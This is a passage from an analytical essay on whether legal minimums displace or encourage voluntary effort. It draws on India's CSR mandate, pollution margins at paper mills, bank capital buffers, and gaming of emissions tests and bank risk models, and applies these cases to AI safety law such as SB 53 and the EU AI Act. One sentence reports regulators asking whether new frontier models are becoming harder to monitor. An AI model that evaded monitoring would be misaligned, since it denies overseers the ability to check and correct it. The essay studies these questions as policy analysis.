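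That last drop overstates the law's effect, because high spenders outside the law also cut back sharply. The covered companies cut their spending by an average of 7.87 million rupees more than those companies did, or about 30 percent of what the covered companies had spent before. The Daily Brief's *Should CSR be compulsory for companies?* cites the full drop as a case of a legal minimum becoming a maximum.

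Some of the drop in spending among companies outside the law is probably reversion to the mean. A company that gives away a tenth of its profit may be in an unusually generous period or having a bad year for profit, and neither usually lasts. The comparison removes this effect if it is equally strong in both groups, which is uncertain because the companies outside the law are smaller. The 30 percent figure may also be too low, because if the mandate made CSR less impressive in general, companies outside the law lost a reason to spend too, and part of their cut was also crowding out.

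Both studies find that total spending rose, and Tantri puts the increase at 82 percent. *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), a Columbia Business School brief on the same research, reports that total spending fell by 33 percent. This seems to be a mistake, because the figure is close to Tantri's for the decline among former high spenders alone.

### Why a company would stop spending more

Rajgopal and Tantri think the law stopped generous spending from working as a signal. Customers and investors can't easily check whether a company is honest or makes good products, but they may take generous spending as a sign of both. The spending is informative only if a worse company would find it too expensive to copy.

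In an example from Dharmapala and Khanna, good companies spend 4 percent of profit on CSR before the law, and bad ones spend nothing. The law then requires the bad companies to spend 2 percent. A bad company can now look like a good one by spending an extra 2 percent of profit instead of 4, so spending 4 percent no longer proves much. The good companies would have to spend more, perhaps 8 percent, to stand out again. If their reputation isn't worth that much to them, they drop to 2 percent like everyone else. In the basic model, this is a fall in *b*.

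An executive quoted in the Columbia brief said giving had been "a big reputation builder" but was now "just about legal compliance". How the companies used the money is also some evidence of this change. According to Tantri, the former high spenders raised their advertising by about 25 percent, roughly as much in rupees as they had cut from CSR. They also published less about their CSR, and used fewer words in it that suggested virtue or good products. By contrast, Dharmapala and Khanna found that fewer of the companies the law covered, most of which had been laggards, advertised at all. Both results make sense if CSR and advertising serve the same purpose. The laggards had to spend more on CSR and saved on advertising, while the leaders found that CSR no longer worked as well and went back to advertising.

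Higher compliance costs could also explain the move to advertising, but only if they rise with CSR spending. Setting up a board committee and writing a CSR policy cost about the same whether a company spends 2 percent or 5 percent. In the basic model, such a fixed cost lowers profit but does not change a leader's choice, because one more unit of effort costs the same as before. Tantri describes a cost that does grow with spending, that of dividing projects into a compulsory 2 percent and a voluntary remainder. This would raise *c*, but it less easily explains why companies would say less about virtue in what they still published.

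Managers may also have taken the figure in the statute as the right amount to spend. In Dharmapala and Khanna's data, spending was widely spread before the law. Afterwards there was a tall spike at 2 percent, as some companies raised their spending to that level and others cut theirs. Something similar happened in the United States after 1993, when Congress limited the tax deduction for executive salaries to $1 million and some companies that had been paying less raised their salaries to that level. This anchoring explains the spike well, but it doesn't explain the extra advertising.

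Dharmapala and Khanna also tested for reversion to the mean by splitting the 45 laggards at 1 percent, roughly the median for all 55 companies. Spending rose in both groups, but if reversion were the main force, it should have fallen in the upper one. The test is limited because it leaves out the ten leaders, whose cut is what needs explaining, and because the law could have raised the laggards' spending enough to hide some reversion. The spike at 2 percent is better evidence, because reversion wouldn't explain why companies cluster at that number.

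Finally, some of the apparent cut may come from a change in what counts as CSR. An earlier draft of *Beyond disclosure*, a study of the same law, notes that companies had often counted donations to temples and political parties as CSR, which the law no longer allowed. A company that kept making these donations would appear to have cut its CSR spending even if it gave as much as before.

I think the lost signal is the best supported of these explanations, but nobody has measured how much of the 30 percent it explains. Dharmapala and Khanna add that compulsion may have weakened insiders' own wish to give.

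### Which companies improved

A company can spend money badly, so higher spending alone doesn't show that the law made companies behave better. In *Beyond disclosure*, Anantharaman, Manchiraju and Misra (2026) found that the environmental and social ratings of Indian companies improved relative to those of similar companies abroad, as did measures of outcomes such as waste and resource use. These gains occurred only in companies that raised their spending substantially and set up independent, expert CSR committees.

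The earlier draft matched 119 Indian companies with 119 foreign ones and followed their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 2011 to 2018. After the law, the Indian companies gained about 3 points relative to the foreign ones. Companies that raised their spending from below 2 percent of profit to above it gained the most, and those that spent nothing throughout had no measurable gain. Ratings improved less when companies gave the money to government funds or to trusts owned by their controlling families. Since companies chose how seriously to comply, the spending and the committees may not have caused all of the difference. Companies whose managers cared about the subject would probably have complied more fully and earned better ratings anyway.

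This is good evidence about companies below the required 2 percent but weak evidence about those above it, because about 94 percent of the sample had been spending less than that. The leaders, roughly seven companies, cut their spending from 6.0 to 3.3 percent of profit. Their ratings did not change measurably, perhaps because they cut the least useful spending first, or just because seven companies are too few to show a change.

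### How many companies spend above 2 percent now

A decade later, exceeding the minimum looks common. Total CSR spending reached 408 billion rupees in the year to March 2025, about four times its level ten years earlier, according to Business Today's *India's Rs 40,794 crore CSR economy* (2026). The government's National CSR Portal, which publishes companies' filings, covers 27,188 companies for the year to March 2024. Of these, 15,345 spent more than the law prescribed, 1,902 spent exactly that amount and 5,721 spent less, according to The CSR Journal's *India Inc. Spent Rs 34908.75 crore on CSR in FY24*. So 56 percent of all the companies exceeded their minimum, or 67 percent if we exclude the 4,220 that are in none of these groups.

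That does not rule out a ceiling, because a company that exceeds the minimum by one rupee counts as above it without being a leader. The excess can be a compliance margin, since it is difficult to make a year's projects cost exactly 2 percent of profit. It can also be an early payment, because companies may now deduct any excess from what they owe in later years.

IndiaSpend's *How India's Rs 34,000 Crore CSR Spending Is Distributed*, which draws on an analysis by Sattva Consulting, found that companies with corporate social responsibility (CSR) budgets under 10 million rupees were far more likely than others to spend more than the law required. Some 765 companies spent at least twice the required amount. Among companies spending 500 million rupees or more, 58 percent missed their requirement in at least one of three years. According to Business Standard (2024), large listed companies as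 a group spent 111 rupees for every 100 required in the year to March 2020, but 99 in the year to March 2023.

The Daily Brief puts total spending by listed companies at 2.65 percent of average profit in the year to March 2024, while Business Standard puts it at 1.91 percent for the year before, a gap too large for one year's growth to explain. The New Indian Express' *CSR spending surges 17.5% to Rs 22,563 crore in FY25* (2026) reports that the number of listed companies spending between 2 and 2.99 percent grew by 26 percent in a year. The number spending between 2 and 2.1 percent grew almost as fast, so the increase looks more like compliance than leadership.

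These counts don't show which companies were leaders before 2014, so they can't overturn the finding that those companies cut back. But they show that many companies, mostly small ones, will exceed a minimum even when the law has made the activity ordinary.

### When a minimum pushes the leader up

The economist Uri Ronnen predicted the opposite in the 1991 article *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*. In Ronnen's model, two companies choose the quality of their products, pay the development costs and then compete on price. Buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality, and they can see exactly how good each product is.

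Without a minimum quality standard, one company chooses high quality and the other low, because two similar products would start a price war. A minimum forces the low-quality company to raise its quality, which makes the products more alike and price competition fiercer. The high-quality company then improves its own product to restore some of the difference.

In a common version of the model, buyers range evenly from those who care nothing about quality to those who care most, and development cost rises with the square of quality. If the leader's quality without a rule is 100, the laggard chooses about 19. A legal minimum of 30 raises the leader's quality to about 102. The leader's price still falls by 8 percent, because the laggard is now a closer competitor, and the leader's profit falls by about a fifth. Above a minimum of about 38, the laggard can't cover its costs and leaves the market.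 At that point the leader is only at 104, so crowding in is small in this version of the model.

A minimum standard costs leaders money in Ronnen's account and can do so in the signalling account too, which is consistent with many leading CSR companies having opposed Section 135. The accounts differ on what the leader does next, which depends partly on whether buyers can see quality above the minimum. If buyers can see only that both products are legal, the leader earns nothing from being better and has no reason to raise its quality.

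But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the Indian law made companies publish their spending, and anyone who read the annual reports could tell 4 percent from 2. Buyers could no longer judge a company's character from the figure, though. The buyers in Ronnen's model pay for quality because they benefit from it themselves. A customer of an Indian paint company doesn't benefit from the school it builds, and cares about the school mainly for what it suggests about the company and its paint. A minimum is much more likely to undermine a reward that depends on what the spending suggests about the company.

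### What outsiders can see of AI safety work

AI safety work includes both kinds. A bank that builds on a general-purpose model benefits directly if the model makes fewer errors, keeps customer data private and resists manipulation. The bank can test for much of this before buying. Ronnen's model is a reasonable guide for such qualities, so a developer whose rivals have had to improve may well improve further.

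Safeguards meant to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon mostly benefit people who never bought the model. A bank that buys the model can't easily test them, and may notice them only when they block a harmless request. If the bank values this work at all, it probably values it as a sign that the supplier is careful. Corporate social responsibility (CSR) in India was in a similar position before 2014.

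Accidents, lawsuits and fines give investors a financial reason to want to know how careful a developer is. Much of what they can see is public, including safety frameworks, model reports and published research. Some large investors may learn more in private. They can learn little from a clean record, because severe accidents are rare enough that a careless developer could also go years without one.

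Recruits are probably the best informed of the three, at least if they are safety researchers. They can judge published papers, they often know people inside the company, and they can ask in interviews how much computing power the safety teams get. A legal minimum does little to hide differences between companies from them, so it should reduce the reward for standing out to recruits less than the reward for standing out to customers.

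Before 2026, publishing a safety framework set a developer apart. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer in California to have one, so merely publishing it distinguishes a developer as little as spending 2 percent distinguishes a company in India. But the law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which should make a strong claim in a framework more believable than it was when voluntary. A developer is rewarded for a strong claim only if someone can tell it from a weak one. Most customers lack the expertise to do that, though public ratings of developers may help them.

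Outsiders can't see much of the work that goes beyond compliance. They can't inspect how well a developer protects its model weights, and publishing the details would help attackers. Developers also don't have to publish their summaries of risk from internal use or the size of their safety research teams. If developers do less of this work, the loss of a reputational signal can't be the reason, because the work earned them little reputation to begin with. The Indian result applies best to work that developers once showed off and that rivals must now partly match, such as detailed model reports and outside testing before release.

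## Why polluters and banks keep a margin above the minimum

A company may exceed a legal minimum so that a bad month doesn't put it in violation, rather than to impress anyone. Such a company does more when the minimum rises, to preserve its margin. India's most generous companies, by contrast, cut back once the law required something close to what they were already doing.

A paper mill can't control its discharges exactly, partly because the microbes that clean its wastewater react to temperature and acidity. Suppose a mill may discharge up to 100 units of pollution a month, and its monthly discharges follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units. If it averaged 100, it would break the limit in half of all months. To keep breaches to 2.5 percent of months, it would have to average about 80, because only 2.5 percent of results on a bell curve lie more than 1.96 standard deviations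 above the average.

If the regulator lowers the limit to 90, the mill has to cut its average from 80 to about 70, because it still needs a 20-unit margin to protect it against a fine. Someone who took the mill for a leader when it averaged 80 might have expected the stricter limit to make no difference, because in the basic model a company that already complies doesn't respond.

Suppose a second mill also averages 80, but does so because its owners want a clean river. If the regulator relaxes the limit to 110, the first mill lets its average rise to 90, while the second stays at 80. Some effort that looks voluntary would therefore disappear if lawmakers weakened or repealed the rule.

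The margin also depends on how much results vary. A mill that halves its standard deviation to 5 can average 90 at the same risk, so better control of the process lets it pollute more. Measuring over a longer period also reduces variation. If the limit applied to the average of 12 months, and each month varied independently, good and bad months would partly cancel out. The original standard deviation of 10 would fall to about 2.9 for the yearly average, and the mill could average 94.

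How often a mill is willing to risk a breach depends on the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator imposes it. Suppose the mill would discharge 150 units without treatment, and each unit it removes costs $1,000 a month. The table shows the mill's cheapest choice when the limit is 100 and the standard deviation is 10.

| Expected fine per breach | Average discharge | Share of months in breach |
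|---|---|---|
| $370,000 | 77 | 1% |
| $185,000 | 80 | 2% |
| $92,500 | 84 | 5% |
| $60,000 | 150 | 100% |

Doubling the expected fine from $185,000 lowers discharges even though the mill was already complying in 98 percent of months. Halving it makes the mill less careful. Below about $70,000, however, the mill saves money by switching off its treatment plant and paying the fine every month, so a penalty that is too small may produce no margin.

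### Evidence from water pollution

American water law is a good place to look for such margins, because each plant's permit sets a numerical limit and the plant reports its discharges every month. One standard measure is biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the amount of oxygen that organic waste removes from the water as it decays.

Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, used monthly discharge figures from plants across the country between 1991 and 1999. Plants with more variable discharges had lower median discharges, as expected if they were keeping a margin. But the plants were cleaner than a margin alone would explain.

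*Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution* (Horowitz 2001) gives figures from an earlier stage of the research. The usual limit on BOD was 30 milligrams per litre, and plants often discharged about 6. To isolate chance variation, Horowitz dropped plants whose discharges had changed lastingly, for instance because of new equipment, which left 764 plants, mostly wastewater treatment works. The analysis predicts that, without chance variation, these plants would discharge about 60 percent of the permitted amount, or 18 milligrams under the usual limit. For a plant discharging 6 milligrams, chance would then explain roughly the drop from 18 to 6, and something else would explain the drop from 30 to 18.

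Horowitz thinks the rest of the margin is mainly due to community pressure. Plants in richer places were less likely to break their limits, although the study measured the effects of community characteristics imprecisely. Managers may also keep a margin because variable results make it hard to show that they are doing a good job. Some may not realise how far below the limit their plants are. The median plant had less than a 1 percent chance of a violation, but between 10 and 25 percent of plants had no such margin, and some of those were seriously in breach.

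Horowitz warns that a stricter limit would not necessarily reduce discharges by the same amount, since plants that are clean for other reasons have less need to respond. Chance variation may also shrink as a plant gets cleaner. If it shrinks in proportion to discharges, as Horowitz assumes when calculating the risk of violation, lowering the limit from 100 to 90 reduces discharges at the mill in the example from 80 to 72 instead of 70.

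A more direct test is whether plants that already comply respond when the threat of punishment changes. Shimshack and Ward (2008) tested this in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, using 14 years of data between 1990 and 2004 from 251 pulp and paper mills in 28 states. On average, the mills discharged 38 percent of the BOD that their permits allowed and 31 percent of the suspended solids, the particles that cloud water. About 1 percent of mills were in violation in an average month. Yet about half of all BOD violations came from mills whose median discharge was less than half their limit, so even a mill with a large margin had some reason to worry about accidents.

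State regulators imposed only 39 fines for these pollutants over the whole period. Shimshack and Ward compared the discharges of the other mills in a state during the year after a fine with each mill's own usual level, adjusting for the season and long-term trends. Discharges fell by about 6 percent for BOD and 8 percent for suspended solids, mostly because mills that were already complying cut their discharges further.

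They also estimated the effect at different points in the range of discharges. BOD fell by 4.1% of the permitted amount at the dirtier end, where only a tenth of results were higher, and by 2.6% at the cleaner end, where three-quarters were higher. Discharges at both points were well within the legal limit.

Fines tend to follow unusually bad periods, so some improvement might have happened anyway. Shimshack and Ward reduce this problem by measuring each mill against its long-run average instead of the month that led to the fine. When they reassigned the fines at random among the mills, the effect almost vanished, which makes a nationwide cause such as an economic downturn unlikely. The study explains why discharges rose and fell from year to year, but doesn't address why they were so far below the limits.

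The BOD response was strongest at mills where chance variation created the most risk of a violation, which is consistent with mills keeping a margin to avoid accidental violations. Suspended solids, however, fell most at mills at risk of exceeding their BOD limit, probably because the same treatment removes both pollutants. A margin kept for one rule can therefore also reduce a pollutant that was unlikely to exceed its own limit.

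The fines were surprisingly small, averaging $32,700 with a median of $9,000. Mills received roughly one for every 15 months they spent in breach, so the expected fine for a month in breach was only about $2,000. They must have feared something more, such as higher penalties later, lawsuits or bad publicity. Shimshack and Ward suggest that a fine signals a regulator's general willingness to be tough.

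### When neighbours demand more than the law

Interviews at pulp mills help explain the rest of the effort. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) studied 14 mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Nine of them, all in North America, had figures that could be compared with their permits. These nine discharged an average of 38 percent of the permitted BOD, almost exactly the figure in the larger American study, but individual mills ranged from 18 to 85 percent.

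If mills kept a similar margin below their limits, those with looser limits should have discharged more. The correlation between a mill's BOD limit and its discharge was only 0.46, but nine mills are too few to distinguish that from chance or to rule out a strong effect of the limits.

Two mills in Washington state show what else may matter. They faced the same laws and regulators, but one stood in the middle of a city whose economy no longer depended on it, and the other was the main employer in a small town. The city mill's environmental manager met local environmental groups two or three times a month. It discharged about 1,270 kilograms of BOD a day, against an estimated 4,730 for the small-town mill. (The second figure adjusts for a dirtier process that the mill used for part of its production.)

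Differences among the mills' managers also seem to have mattered nearly everywhere. Before analysing the pollution data, Kagan and colleagues rated how committed each mill's management was to environmental protection. More committed managers tended to run cleaner mills, with a correlation of 0.76 for BOD. Money may explain some of this, since companies that had been more profitable earlier in the decade tended to have more committed managers and better equipment.

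In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002), managers described the need for public acceptance as a "social licence". One mill reported spending $13 million on an odour-control system that no law required, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. Mills also built treatment plants with more capacity than their permits demanded, so that a breakdown wouldn't cause a serious violation. The paper compares this margin to driving 5 miles an hour below the speed limit on a well-policed road.

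The odour system is a different kind of effort because the mill was responding to neighbours who could smell the result, and wasn't close to breaching any rule. Like the buyers in Ronnen's model, the neighbours benefited directly from better quality and could judge it for themselves, so a legal minimum gave them little reason to stop wanting improvements. Regulation may even have strengthened their position. Kagan and colleagues found that activists and investors used a mill's permit as a benchmark, and treated a serious breach as a reason to distrust its managers.

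But outside pressure could reduce a mill's pollution only so much. One Canadian mill spent about C$1 billion on new facilities and began making pulp without chlorine. The paper was cream-coloured and more expensive, too few customers wanted it, and the mill went back to using some chlorine. Across the industry, the largest reductions in pollution came from expensive equipment that mills installed because of existing or expected rules. According to Kagan and colleagues, this was partly because a rule gave each mill an implicit assurance that its competitors would have to pay for the same equipment.

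### Banks rebuild their margins

Banks also hold more capital than regulators require. Capital is the funding that comes from a bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily.

A bank that holds exactly the minimum capital would breach the requirement after any unexpected loss. Its supervisor would then intervene, and the bank might have to sell new shares when investors were least willing to buy them. Holding a surplus avoids this but uses more of the owners' money.

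British data help to show what happens to the surplus when the minimum rises. For many years, UK supervisors set a separate requirement for each bank, above the international minimum of 8 percent, and changed it as they reassessed the bank's risks. Researchers can therefore observe banks whose minimums changed at different times. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because supervisors probably raised requirements for banks they had begun to worry about, and those banks might have wanted more capital anyway.

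*Capital requirements and bank behavior in the UK* (Francis and Osborne, 2012) found that these individual requirements affected the capital ratios banks wanted to hold. *The impact of capital requirements on bank lending* (Bridges, Gregory and colleagues, 2014) studied UK banks from 1990 to 2011 and found that banks gradually rebuilt their surpluses after their requirements increased.

Suppose a bank has capital of 12 percent and its minimum rises from 9 to 10 percent. Its surplus immediately shrinks from 3 points to 2 because one point now counts as required capital. If the bank wants its old margin back, it will gradually raise its capital to 13 percent. A researcher who measured the surplus after a month might conclude that the rule had crowded out voluntary capital, but after a few years the bank would have its full surplus again and more capital than before. Anyone measuring the effect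 of AI rules that have applied for only a year or two could make the same mistake.

But a bank can also raise its ratio without adding capital, by lending less or moving into safer assets. Francis and Osborne found that banks adjusted both their capital and their lending. Some banks can also raise the ratio by manipulating their own risk estimates. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to lending less or holding safer assets would be to restrict what a model can do or who can use it instead of making the model itself safer.

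Margins can also be too large for the public good. If banks refuse to lend in a crisis to preserve their surplus capital, businesses that need credit suffer. The Bank of England has announced measures to make it easier for banks to use their capital to support lending in such periods. In December 2025, its financial policy committee weighed the risk of future crises against the higher cost of borrowing and judged that the right level of Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses most readily, was around 13 percent of risk-weighted assets for the system as a whole.

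### Where AI law could create a margin

A mill keeps its pollution a margin below the legal limit because it knows the limit, expects the regulator to notice a breach, and would lose something if caught. AI law meets these conditions for only some duties.

Among AI rules, reporting deadlines are the clearest case where a developer might keep a margin. A developer with 15 days to report a critical incident under SB 53 will probably aim to finish in fewer, in case an investigation takes longer than expected. A numerical threshold in a safety framework could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model scores 50 percent on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Scores vary with how testers word the questions and how hard they try, so a careful developer might add the safeguards at 40 percent.

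But California lets developers choose most of their own thresholds. If our mill could set its own limit, it could promise to stay below 120 units and discharge 100. That would leave a margin of 20, but the river would be dirtier than under a fixed limit of 100, where the same margin would mean discharging 80.

Vague duties can also widen the margin. Suppose the mill doesn't know its exact limit but thinks an inspector will set it at around 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Combined with the variation in the mill's own discharges, this gives a standard deviation of about 14, so the mill has to average about 72 to keep the risk of a breach at 2.5 percent. The Act's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity could lead developers to exceed the minimum in the same way, but only if they expect the AI Office to enforce it. If they don't, they can easily interpret the vague duty in their own favor.

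A developer also has difficulty knowing how large its margin should be. Shimshack and Ward had up to 168 monthly reports from each mill, and the mills could use the same data to learn how much their discharges varied. A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, each different from the last. It can estimate how much a test score varies, but it can't estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, because it has little or no record of the most severe harms.

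Violations by AI developers are hard to detect for similar reasons. The mills also reported their own discharges, but inspectors could take samples, and employees who falsified reports risked prison. Regulators can check whether an AI developer published a document on time, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether it had tried hard to uncover a dangerous ability in its model.

Maximum penalties are much higher in the EU than in California. Christoph estimated Alphabet's maximum EU fine at more than €9 billion, which implies annual turnover of over €300 billion. At that rate, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation is less than two minutes of revenue. It would take thousands of such fines to reach the EU maximum.

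Shimshack and Ward point out, though, that a fine matters relative to what the company gains by breaking the rule, so revenue isn't quite the right comparison. Filing an incident report on time costs a developer very little, so a $1 million fine could be plenty to ensure that it does. But suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would lose 1 percent of it, or $100 million, by holding a model back for another month of safety work. A $1 million fine wouldn't make the delay worthwhile, even if the fine were certain. The EU maximum would be $300 million, which would outweigh the loss if the developer thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of paying it.

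These reasons for keeping a margin don't apply to safety research, because no law sets a minimum for it. Safety research might still benefit indirectly, just as suspended solids fell when mills worried about BOD. For example, a developer that builds better monitoring to catch reportable incidents also gives its researchers more examples of how models misbehave. Research without such a connection doesn't benefit from a margin and will depend on the developer having other reasons to value it.

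### EU enforcement since August 2026

The EU has had its enforcement powers for only four months. The AI Office sent its first letters in August, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found them more demanding than the title suggested. The AI Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

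Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing to answer. The AI Office has also improved its chances of finding problems that companies don't disclose. According to Mätzler, it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

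The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

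These questions may lead developers to do more than they otherwise would, since each must now explain to a regulator what it changed after an incident. But no fine had become public by late November. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to develop the capacity to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

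Evidence from paper mills gives some support to the letter's first demand. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, found that one fine reduced violations statewide by about two-thirds the following year. They detected no effect from nonmonetary sanctions, and an additional fine improved compliance much more than an additional inspection did. Information requests differ from the warnings that mills received because they can uncover evidence for a later fine. But if developers come to believe that no fine will follow, the requests will probably do little to maintain a margin.

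A small increase in enforcement may not be enough. *Certainty of Punishment*, which examines wastewater from American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001, found that making punishment more likely or more severe could be counterproductive when enforcement was weak. Both worked when enforcement was strong, and likelihood mattered more than severity. It is uncertain whether this applies to a few AI developers that a single office supervises, because they would all notice the first fine and each could expect the same officials to examine its work next.

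## Working to the test in car emissions, air monitoring and bank risk models

A paper mill's permit limits the pollution that harms the river, so a mill that cuts pollution to avoid a fine makes the river cleaner. Many other rules rely on a measurement that is only correlated with the hazard, such as a car's emissions in a laboratory or a bank's own estimate of its risk. A company can then comply by improving the measurement without reducing the hazard. Higher fines may make this worse, because they raise the reward for a good test result.

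Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how such rewards can reduce the effort that nobody measures. One of their examples is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and who may then neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In a version for safety, a company chooses between effort *x*, which the regulator measures, and effort *y*, which it doesn't. The payoff is

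*b*·*x* + *b*·*y* − (½*x*² + ½*y*² + *k*·*x*·*y*)

The last term makes each kind of effort more expensive as the company does more of the other, perhaps because the same engineers do both. Given *x*, the company's best choice of *y* is *b* − *k*·*x*. If *b* is 6 and *k* is ½, a company free to choose puts 4 units into each. The table shows what happens when a law requires more of *x*.

| Measured effort *x* | Unmeasured effort *y* | Safety if a unit of *y* protects as much as a unit of *x* | Safety if it protects three times as much |
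|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no rule) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |

With these numbers, each extra unit of *x* reduces *y* by half a unit. Safety improves if both protect people equally, but if a unit of *y* protects people more than two units of *x* do, as in the last column, safety falls even though the company complies perfectly. If *k* were zero, the two kinds of effort wouldn't compete and the rule would simply set a minimum. If *k* were negative, because tools built for one kind of work helped with the other, the rule would increase unmeasured effort.

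Effort that only improves the test result is the extreme case. It protects nobody, so any *y* it displaces is a pure loss. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who can't measure an important task may do better to weaken the rewards for the tasks it can measure. A regulator can also try to measure more of the hazard, or make its measurements harder to predict.

### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

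For years, the EU set limits on the carbon dioxide (CO₂) that new cars emitted in a standard laboratory test. In *From Laboratory to Road*, the International Council on Clean Transportation (2018), a research organisation, compared the official figures with the fuel use of about 1.3 million cars. Cars on the road emitted 8 percent more than their official figures in 2001 and 39 percent more in 2017.

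Over that period, the official average for new cars fell by 30 percent, from about 170 grams per kilometre to 119. With the gap added to each figure, the average on the road fell by only 10 percent, from about 184 grams to 165. About two-thirds of the official improvement therefore appeared only in laboratory tests.

Much of this was legal. Manufacturers could prepare a test car with a fully charged battery and well-inflated tyres, and use favourable estimates of its weight and air resistance. The test left out air conditioning and fast driving, so part of the gap would have existed without any gaming. That part should have been fairly stable, but the gap grew fastest after the EU tied penalties to the official figures.

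Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured the growth of the gap with fuel records from Dutch drivers and then simulated its effects on buyers. Gaming misled buyers about how much fuel a car would use, but it cost carmakers less than building better engines, and competition led them to pass on some of the saving through lower prices. In most of the simulations, buyers gained overall, but the climate did not. Buyers who gain from gaming are unlikely to stop it.

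Volkswagen went further and broke the law. Its diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that detected a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The company admitted that about 11 million cars had such software.

Repeating the official test could not have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, their 2014 report, found that one Volkswagen exceeded the legal limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within it.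 American regulators followed up, and Volkswagen confessed in September 2015.

Europe has since added road tests for nitrogen oxides and a more realistic laboratory test for CO₂. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to check cars already on the market. The new laboratory test narrowed the CO₂ gap, but the gap soon began to grow again. The same organisation's *On the Way to "Real-World" CO₂ Values?* (2024), which used German drivers' fuel records, put it at 8 percent for cars from 2018 and 14 percent for cars from 2022. New cars must now record fuel consumption, so regulators can at least track the gap while it is still small.

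### Air quality on days without monitoring

A company that knows when a test will take place doesn't need to tamper with it. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors for particle pollution sampled the air only one day in six, on dates that the federal regulator published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used daily satellite images of haze to see what happened on the other five days.

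Pollution near these monitors was about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. Weekly patterns such as commuting can't explain this, because on a six-day cycle the monitored day falls on a different weekday each time. The difference was larger when pollution was high and an area risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments as well as polluters helped coordinate the reductions.

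If pollution is 100 on each unmonitored day and 98.4 on the monitored one, the true average is 99.7, about 1.4 percent above the official reading. That error is small for most places, but it can matter for a city just above the standard, because failing the standard brings stricter controls on local industry.

A random schedule would make it much harder to time emissions for unmonitored days, and a monitor that runs every day leaves no such days. Many sites have moved to continuous monitors as the technology has improved. Zou could detect the problem only because satellites had independently measured the same air.

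### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks are a closer parallel to AI because they designed the measurements used to regulate them. Capital rules give each asset a risk weight, which is higher for riskier assets. If the requirement is 8 percent, a €100 loan with a weight of 100 percent needs €8 of capital, and one with a weight of 50 percent needs €4. The international rules called Basel II let large banks calculate these weights with their own models, which supervisors had to approve. The hope was that banks would set more accurate weights than a fixed table because they knew their borrowers.

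*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies the change in Germany, where banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time from 2007. For a while, the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under fixed weights, so the paper could compare loans within one bank, and loans to the same borrower from different banks.

The loans under banks' own models received lower risk weights but defaulted more often. In an earlier, 2016 version of the paper, the models underestimated the default rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Honest error could produce a gap like that, especially during a financial crisis, but the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known about the risk that their regulatory models left out. Underreporting was also greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

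*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern in the United States. It examined loans that several banks make jointly to one company. Each bank reports its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. Because the borrower is the same, the estimates should differ only through honest disagreement, but banks with less capital reported systematically lower risk. Across a bank's portfolio, the difference in reported default risk could reach about 1 percentage point.

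Regulators responded with simpler rules as a backstop. A leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposure, whatever its models predict. A second rule, the output floor, limits how much a bank can lower its risk-weighted assets by using its own models. If the standard formula gives €100 billion, the bank must count at least €72.5 billion, even if its own models give €50 billion. The EU is phasing this in by 2030. The European Central Bank also inspected models at 65 large banks between 2016 and 2021, and its corrections added about €275 billion to their risk-weighted assets.

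A simple rule also has weaknesses. Under a leverage ratio alone, a risky loan needs no more capital than a safe government bond, which gives banks a reason to prefer the loan. The leverage ratio works as a backstop because its weaknesses differ from those of the models, and a bank has to satisfy both.

### Compute thresholds as the measurement

SB 53 and the AI Act use computing power to determine when their main safety duties begin, with thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations respectively. Legislators chose this measure because developers can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and developers have several ways to get more ability from less computing power.

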